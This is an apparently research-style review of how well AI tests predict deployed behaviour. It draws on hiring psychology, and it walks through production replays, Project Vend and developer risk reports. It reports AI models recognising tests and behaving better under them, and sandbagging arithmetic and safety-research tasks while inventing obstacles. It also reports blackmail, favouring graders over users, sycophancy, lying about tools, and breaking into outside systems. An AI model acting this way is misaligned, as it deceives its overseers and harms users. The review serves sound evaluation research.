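Exploits can raise some models' scores systematically more than others', unlike the random noise in the formula above. Models that are better at programming may also be better at finding exploits, in which case they would gain the most and the ranking could even stay the same. But if one developer has trained its models not to exploit graders and another hasn't, the ranking could favour the less trustworthy model. Testers can read the transcripts of high-scoring runs to find out which has happened, though this takes much longer than reading a leaderboard.

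### Can a ranking survive when the scores don't?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has also tried to explain how they drove progress despite their faults. A central part of his defence is that rankings can be reliable even when the scores aren't.

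The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. The old scores were therefore too high as estimates of accuracy on new photographs, but still useful for choosing a good program.

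A test can still rank models correctly if preparation helps them all by similar amounts, or if the models differ by much more than their gains from preparation do. Suppose those gains vary independently between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one model is really 20 points better than another, the test will rank them in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. If it is 3 points better, that rises to about 34%. The ImageNet result is therefore better evidence that scores track progress over several years than that they correctly rank this month's leading models.

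In 2024, Hardt and two colleagues proposed making preparation more equal by giving every model the same training on the type of task before testing it. The College Board once tried something similar by giving SAT candidates a booklet with advice and a full practice test. In an experiment, the booklet raised maths scores by about 8 points and had no significant effect on verbal scores.

Training every model equally before a test has drawbacks for a buyer. Outsiders often can't train a company's closed model. The results also show how well a model could do after extra training rather than how well the released version does. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough.

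### Do interactive tests resist coaching?

An interactive test is harder to memorise than a list of questions because later messages depend on what the system does. A model that had seen the Mei Davis task in training might know the amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, but it would still have to find her order, follow the conversation and make the right change to the database.

That is only partial protection. SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark, but models still benefited from knowing the original fixes. In LMArena, anyone can type a new prompt, but developers can still train for voters' tastes and pick the version voters like best. An agent trained against one user simulator may learn habits that suit that simulator, such as relying on customers to volunteer their order number and email address. An interactive test also gives an agent more chances to interfere with the scoring than a multiple-choice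 exam does, because the agent needs tools to do the task.

Changing the details of each task would help against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned how a particular simulator or grader works. Testers would have to change the simulator or grader as well. A model that recognises the test and behaves differently is a separate problem, because it can do so without any preparation.

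### Questions with no answers yet

Forecasting contests offer the clearest protection against contamination, because no training data can contain the answer to a question such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver next quarter.

*FutureEval* describes how the forecasting website Metaculus tests AI systems in this way. Metaculus gives the major models the same fixed prompt on most of its open questions and scores them as the answers become known. In its tournaments, developers enter their own bots, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus compared the top ten bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 of those questions.

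The other kinds of preparation remain possible. Developers can train on old forecasting questions, although this probably teaches real forecasting skill. They can also enter several bots and advertise the winner. If the ten best bots are chosen on the same questions used to compare them with the professionals, they get the same advantage as the best of 27 model versions. Choosing them on questions that the professionals didn't answer would avoid this.

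A contestant may also be able to copy someone else's forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a similar benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, so a program that repeated that price would have beaten most of them without making its own forecast.

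## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, so a good result may show only how a model behaves in tests. A similar problem arises with job applicants, who try to make a good impression on whoever assesses them. Psychologists call this impression management, and it ranges from describing real achievements in the best light to flattery and lies. Unlike coaching, it needs no preparation, because applicants only have to know that they are being assessed.

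### Making a good impression

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) pooled earlier research on how job candidates present themselves. Impression management correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings but at only 0.15 with job performance. These correlations imply that about 66% of candidates in the top half for impression management would be in the top half of interview ratings, but only about 55% would be in the top half for job performance. Unstructured interviews were especially vulnerable to impression management.

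Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, found a much weaker correlation between impression management and interview ratings, 0.22 across 18 articles. They also report a correlation of 0.24 with job performance ratings, but that figure is for impression management at work. It doesn't show whether conduct in an interview predicts later performance, so it isn't comparable with the 0.15.

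| Tactic | Interview ratings | Job performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting oneself | 0.24 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Pleasing the other person | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Boasting seems to help less with supervisors, perhaps because they have seen the employee's work. But the 0.18 comes from only 730 people, and its difference from 0.24 could easily be chance. Employees who try to please the boss do tend to get better ratings. Most hiring studies use supervisors' ratings as their criterion, so it partly reflects impression management too.

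The correlation also depended on who gave the interview rating. It was 0.27 when the rater was the person the applicant was trying to impress, and 0.11, not significantly different from zero, when the rater was an observer. Some tactics seem to backfire. *Managing and Creating an Image in the Interview* (Swider, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) found that self-promotion was associated with higher interview scores (0.20), while extensive "image creation" was associated with lower ones (−0.19).

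### Does it make interviews predict less well?

If a candidate charms the interviewer, the score partly reflects charm. This lowers the interview's validity only if charm has little to do with doing the job well. Let r be the validity of the interview, a the correlation between impression management and interview scores, and b the correlation between impression management and job performance. If an employer could strip the impression management out of the scores, the validity of what remained would be

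r′ = (r − ab) / √(1 − a²)

The numerator removes the part of the validity that impression management accounts for, and the denominator adjusts for the narrower spread of the remaining scores. For a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, the figures from Barrick and colleagues give 0.40, so removing impression management would make the interview slightly less valid. Removing it would help only if b were below about 0.10, and even if b were zero, the validity would rise to about 0.48.

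These inputs come from different meta-analyses with different corrections, so the gap between 0.42 and 0.40 means little. But they don't suggest that impression management seriously harms validity on average. Melchers, Ingold and colleagues also describe the evidence on whether it harms validity as limited.

One possible reason is that making a good impression is part of many jobs. In *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues put 92 employed people through a simulated selection process and asked their real supervisors to rate their work. Impression management in the interview was not significantly related to those ratings, with a correlation of 0.15 when participants reported their own tactics and 0.01 when trained coders watched the videos. With only 92 people, the 0.15 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.06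 to 0.35.

People filled in a personality questionnaire twice, first as applicants and then honestly. Those who had raised their answers more on persistence and organisation got better ratings from their supervisors (0.28 and 0.26), but there was no such link for assertiveness. This fits the idea that raising one's answers reflects a job skill. But people who answer modestly when honest have more room to move up, so the difference may partly measure modesty. Ingold and colleagues acknowledge that the people who raised their answers may also be impressing their supervisors.

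Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, in *Tell me sweet little lies*, interviewed 111 German psychology students twice with the same 20 questions. In one interview, students dressed formally and met a faculty member in a conference room, as if applying for an attractive Master's programme, and the best performers could win 50 euros. For the other, the researchers told them to answer as truthfully as possible, and they met a Master's student in the department's kitchen. Average scores were 3.62 out of 5 for "applicants" and 3.20 for honest answers. The correlations with three outcomes were:

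| Outcome | Applicant interview | Honest interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Academic performance, rated by fellow students | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Helpful conduct at university, self-rated | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Students improved their scores more if they had higher cognitive ability or were better at working out what each question was meant to measure. Those abilities also help in exams, which may be why the applicant interview was the better predictor of grades. It was a much worse predictor of whether students would help others. Part of the 0.51 may come from comparing two honest self-descriptions. The two interviewers also behaved somewhat differently, but the pattern largely held after adjusting for that. The study suggests that self-presentation does the most harm when an employer wants to know how someone will choose to behave.

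### What people can do and what they usually do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people can do at their best, from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*).

In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by average speed and number of corrections in ordinary shifts, and maximum performance by short timed trials. Typical and maximum speed correlated at only about 0.15 among new cashiers and between 0.3 and 0.4 among experienced ones. A manager who picked the fastest cashiers in a timed trial would often have missed the fastest on a normal day.

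Researchers describe maximum performance as what people do when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. Everyone then tries hard, so differences in their results mostly reflect ability. In Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart*, 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up hardware prices online. During the maximum-performance period they were more motivated, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on effort. Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern for teamwork among business students, where ability alone predicted maximum performance, but ability and motivation both predicted typical performance.

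The correlation between typical and maximum performance seems to be stronger on average than in the cashier study. In *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, Beus and Whitman (2012) put it at 0.42 across studies, so about 64% of the people in the top half when watched would also be in the top half on ordinary days. But Sackett cautioned in 2007 that few studies had measured both kinds of performance in the same way, at the same time and with equal reliability. Such mismatches can make the correlation look weaker than it is.

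An exam benchmark measures an AI model's maximum performance, so the score is still valid if the model realises it is being tested and does its best. A test of whether a refund agent lies to customers is meant to measure how the agent typically behaves, and the result can be invalid if the agent recognises the test.

### What models say about themselves

In *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many questions they saw at once. The models described themselves as more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and less anxious, when they saw more questions at once, which made the purpose easier to guess. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move an average person to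 about the 88th percentile.

Developers have long since replaced those models, so the effect sizes are out of date. The design is still useful because the questions stayed the same while the clues about their purpose changed. Rewording or reordering the questions didn't remove the effect.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks that measured tendencies such as risk-taking and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Training models to follow instructions made their self-descriptions more stable and more like people's, but the self-descriptions did not reliably predict behaviour. Instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did.

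A model's description of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves, even when the description is stable and sounds sensible. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) makes a similar argument without new experiments. A model can learn to write "I may be wrong" and still be as overconfident as before.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning it does not necessarily change how the model behaves.

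In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, which means that if we draw one test and one real conversation at random, it gives the test the higher probability 83% of the time. A human comparison group reached 0.92. If Gemini's estimates for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, it could sort an even mix of the two with about 75% accuracy.

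The researchers asked the question directly, and a model might never have considered it unprompted. Other testers look for models that raise the subject themselves. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a developer's report on a model's tests) says that in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found no egregious misconduct in early versions of the model, but saw so much stated awareness of testing that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

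The number of times a model says it is being tested is only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. A developer could train a model to stop mentioning tests, and the count would fall to zero even if the model recognised them as often as before.

In one variation of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The difference suggests that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. But the researchers didn't randomly assign these conclusions, so whatever made the model decide that a run was real might also have made it more likely to blackmail.

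If the model's belief about whether it was being tested caused the entire difference, and it correctly identified 75% of tests and 75% of real use, it would misbehave in about 19% of tests of this scenario and about 43% of real cases. With perfect recognition, the figures would be 6.5% and 55.1%. Tests can therefore greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in real use, even if it often guesses wrong about whether it is being tested.

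To establish cause, researchers have to change the recognition itself. Three pieces of work from 2025 did this in different ways:

- Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, intervened on what OpenAI models believed about being tested. Awareness of the test made covert rule-breaking less common, and unawareness made it more common.
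- Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately in some cases.
- Hua, Qin and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a certain kind of label to its code only in tests. Suppressing the recognition made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt gave the test away.

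The third experiment provides the clearest evidence because the researchers knew how they had trained the model to behave outside tests. It also shows that interfering with a model's internal activity can work as a remedy, at least for a harmless habit trained into the model. With a released model, nobody knows the correct result, and the interference may change more than whether the model treats the situation as a test. Together, the three experiments make it hard to argue that recognizing a test has no effect on behavior, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

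### Doing worse than one could

Models sometimes have a reason to underperform deliberately on a test. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models arithmetic tests along with documents describing the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents said a good score would have good consequences, but 34% when they said a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills.

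In a newer case, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra drop working solutions and make up obstacles during actual work. The company then compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as research on making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, showed essentially no gap.

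The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

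Here the trigger was the purpose of the work, not the suspicion of a test. But the result undermines an assumption behind every capability benchmark, that the model tries to do well. A coding benchmark that presents its tasks in only one way would report only one of the two figures. A tester could also easily miss the gap by chance. If the graded items were independent, a tester would need about 490 items under each description to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 16%.

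### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to give whoever scores it what they prefer. Developers already tune models to the preferences of LMArena's voters, but this doesn't show whether a model would still favor the scorer's preferences when they conflict with the user's interests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it did. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

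The beliefs were new, so the models couldn't have been repeating an answer that had earned a reward before. They had to apply what they had just learned about the grader, which makes the result stronger evidence of a general tendency than a high score on a familiar test would be. But it comes from one run of one model, and released models do get safety training.

A shop would not notice such a tendency as long as the same actions satisfied both the grader and the customer. On τ-bench, for example, an agent that had learned to satisfy the automatic check could skip the customer's confirmation every time and still pass. To detect the tendency, the shop would need test cases in which satisfying the grader and serving the customer require different actions.

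### Which conclusions need intent?

In *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion define faking as intentional, whereas impression management can be honest or even unconscious. In their model, faking is the product of capacity, willingness and opportunity, so a candidate who lacks any one of the three won't fake.

Capacity and opportunity apply to AI fairly easily. The model has to recognise the test, and the test has to leave it a choice of how to behave. Willingness is harder to apply, because a model may behave carefully in a test without aiming to impress anyone. It may have been rewarded for careful conduct in situations with invented companies and suspiciously convenient evidence, and would then be careful whenever it sees such things.

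If a model behaves differently when it sees signs of a test, its score is a poor estimate of how it will behave in use, whether or not it meant to look good. A shop whose agent issues wrong refunds loses the same amount of money either way. Testers can measure the change in behavior by keeping the task the same and varying the signs, as Salecha and colleagues did with the number of questions and OpenAI did with the purpose of the work.

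Other conclusions do require something like a goal, including that the model will look for new clues when testers remove the old ones, hide its awareness if stating it has drawbacks, and behave well until misbehaving benefits it. A habit tied to particular clues should fade as those clues disappear, while a model trying to find out whether it is in a test should switch to the remaining clues. Højmark and colleagues' result is some evidence for the second possibility, because their models acted on newly taught beliefs, but it doesn't show that the models conceal anything.

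### Are live tests easier to recognise?

Needham and colleagues found that models were better at spotting tests in agentic settings than in chats. This is a problem because agentic tests are the ones most often used to study behavior. Test designers who simulate a workplace have to invent a company, its staff, its files and its tools, and any of these can look wrong.

The way simulated users write can also reveal a test. In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 59% of one simulator's messages contained a dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. A message with a dash is about 35 times as likely to come from that simulator as from a person. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, one such message raises the probability of a test from 0.1% to about 3%, and three would raise it to about 98% if the messages were independent. They aren't quite independent, because some people use dashes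 all the time, but a long conversation offers many other clues.

Static multiple-choice questions are more obviously tests than most simulations are. This does little harm when the questions test knowledge, unless the model has a reason to fail. It matters more when they test conduct, because what a model chooses in writing may not match what it does with real tools. But static prompts can be hard to recognise as tests if the tester takes them from real traffic, so how closely a test resembles ordinary use matters more than whether it is live.

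Research on people gives mixed evidence on live formats. Buehl and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which candidates exaggerated their grades less to a computer than to an interviewer in the room, and a 2007 study in which follow-up questions meant to expose faking increased it. Longer observation should help, because people can't stay on their best behaviour for weeks. But a model doesn't tire as people do, and each turn gives it more evidence about whether the customer is real. A longer interactive test could therefore bring a cashier closer to typical performance but move a model further from it.

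## Have tests before release matched what was seen after it?

The most direct way to judge a test is to compare its results with what the system did after release. Developers rarely publish both. One of the best-documented comparisons comes from OpenAI's own account of a failure.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

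Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said it felt slightly off. Their worries were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

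OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched because of positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the good offline scores did not predict how sycophantic the model would be. The A/B test's failure is more surprising, because it was a live test on real users with their own problems. But it measured approval, and flattery raises approval. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this update's training rewards, so the A/B test partly checked whether the model had learned what the training rewarded. A larger test would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

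The hands-on testers came closest to matching what was seen after release, but this is only one case. It doesn't show that an expert's unease is a good predictor, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. An expert's free-form conversation with a model also resembles an unstructured interview, which has a poor record in hiring.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to interactive testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Comments can reveal more than a thumbs-up, though volunteers may not resemble ordinary users.

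### Replaying real conversations

A test for sycophancy helps only once someone has thought of sycophancy. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations", which start from what people actually ask instead of a list of known problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a later version of the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It works as follows:

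1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

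The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
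| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. It was furthest off on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast.

Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any method that separates common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones will get a high correlation, because some kinds are about 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the assumption that rates had not changed since the previous model.

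Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would beat that simple assumption, but it was no better overall, though it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. In the 8 categories where the replay predicted a change that large, it was closer than the old rate in four and further off in four.

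The replay was more accurate than a set of past prompts that OpenAI had saved because they had caused trouble. Among the kinds of banned content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the saved prompts predicted 7. This fits the argument that inputs chosen to produce failures are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

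The researchers didn't use hand-written scenarios to forecast rates, so the study doesn't show how accurate such forecasts would have been. It compared the scenarios with replays only on how easily a model could recognise them as tests. A detector labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every conventional test, including hand-written scenarios and exam questions.

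The same grader judged the forecasts and the real replies, so the close matches show that a replay can predict the grader's verdicts, not that it can predict harm to users. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, but after the launch it improved its method and revised them before looking at the outcomes.

Even so, this is unusually strong evidence by the standards of AI testing, because it includes numerical forecasts, measured outcomes and a simple rival method. Replaying past traffic would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. That was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in this period, so this one case is weak evidence of how many others such a search would miss.

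### What the user would have said next

A replay is a static test, because the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. If a new refund agent asks for an order number, the replay ends there. If the old agent annoyed the customer, the new one has to respond to an angry customer in a conversation that already contains the old agent's replies.

Using old conversations seems to have caused less error than one might expect. Williams and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4 test with conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4, to separate the effect of old conversations from that of technical differences between the test and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They say they have since fixed the main difference they suspected. Simulating several further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts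 in early trials.

But the graders looked only at the last reply, so neither the forecast nor the outcome counted harm that builds up over a long conversation. A model that gives in to a customer's fifth plea for a refund might pass a replay that contains only two pleas. Emotional reliance, which GPT-5.4 encouraged three times as often as forecast, may also depend on many turns of conversation, though the study doesn't test this.

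Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Without extra help, the simulated sessions fooled a GPT-5.4 judge 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A human engineer might still spot differences that the judge missed.

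The method also can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the team suggests combining it with methods for estimating rare behaviours.

### Whose conversations?

This test is realistic because it uses real conversations, but people wrote them to get help with their health, work or relationships, not to test future models. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and published only totals. Automatic removal can't guarantee anonymity, since an unusual illness or a dispute with a named employer may still identify someone.

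Protecting privacy also makes the sample less representative. The main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. People may save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats. An excluded company, such as a shop that runs its refund agent on one of these models, could replay its own customers' conversations, but it would need a legal basis for doing so and enough traffic to find anything uncommon.

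Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, modestly better than guessing.

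### A real shop with a small fridge

Testers can also release a system in one place and watch it closely. For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the company's chat system, while people restocked the shelves.

The idea came from the original version of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the best models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread delivery dates. From these results, a reader could have expected a model to run a shop fairly well, with occasional serious failures.

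The real shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For parts of two days, it also claimed to be a person, and it said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

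So the warning about breakdowns proved more accurate than the prediction of profit. Much of the damage came from haggling and other pressure from customers, which the simulation had left out. Its customers only bought more or less depending on the price and other conditions, whereas Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They aren't typical customers, so their shop may have been harder to run than an ordinary one.

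For the second phase, the team switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius better tools, and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The team had also added a second AI agent as chief executive. This agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the second agent.

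The improvement is hard to attribute to any one change, because the model, tools and instructions all changed while the shop was running. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pushing for discounts, which would have helped profits even if Claudius were as easy to persuade as before. Staff still got it to agree to an onion contract that US law forbids, and one employee persuaded it that a colleague had become the real chief executive.

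Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try the setups from both phases, and they talked the shopkeeper into giving away its stock. So a profit in one office did not guarantee a profit in another, where the customers were new and keen to win. Anthropic had not predicted that the profit would carry over, and had brought in the reporters to find weaknesses. It concluded that simulations "only get you so far", which also applies to a trial with one small group of customers.

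In a more serious setting for supervised deployment, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. The company says that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely once it was back in use. But OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, so the new tests may explain only part of the improvement.

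### Forecasting that nothing terrible will happen

Calculator hacking happens often enough to be counted. Developers also forecast that their models won't cause a catastrophe, but these forecasts are much harder to check.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" because its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. These unplanned break-ins changed a rating that the planned tests had supported.

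In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was more a check of the company's reasoning than an independent test.

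If the risk is low because models are limited, the forecast stops being valid as they improve. A method that can't detect a higher risk would produce the same low estimate for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

Evidence from after release has already had to make up for weak evidence from before it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found the evidence inadequate for the claim that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it. METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

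A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%. The first would expect six months to pass without one with a probability of about 99.5%, and the second with a probability of about 95%. Six such months therefore hardly help to decide between the two forecasts, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

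### Why there is so little evidence

Developers own the logs that would settle most of these questions, and even reviewers with special access can't always publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them. METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

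Developers also miss failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that this search missed. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A further search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A developer that can overlook a break-in in its own test records for seven months can presumably also overlook subtler failures in its users' conversations. Users may not report those failures either, because a customer whose refund goes to the wrong card, for example, may blame the shop rather than the AI.

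Systems also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more within the life of one model than between that model and the next. Changes in the model's standing instructions and in what people ask may explain some of this. A forecast that was right in the first week could be wrong by the second month, even if the test was done correctly.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or falsified. "The risk is low" is consistent with almost any outcome short of disaster. The forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies was specific enough to be proved wrong, and when it was, OpenAI's researchers could find out why.

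Forecasts of danger are the hardest to check. If a developer finds that a model is dangerous and doesn't release it, nobody learns whether the test was right. If the developer retrains the model before release, the forecast describes a version that no one will use. This is severe range restriction, because outsiders see only the models that passed. Developers may see more, since they often use a model before the public can. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model in August. Records of how it behaved could show whether the company's tests had predicted that behaviour, but those records are private.

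## How should an interactive test be built and combined with other tests?

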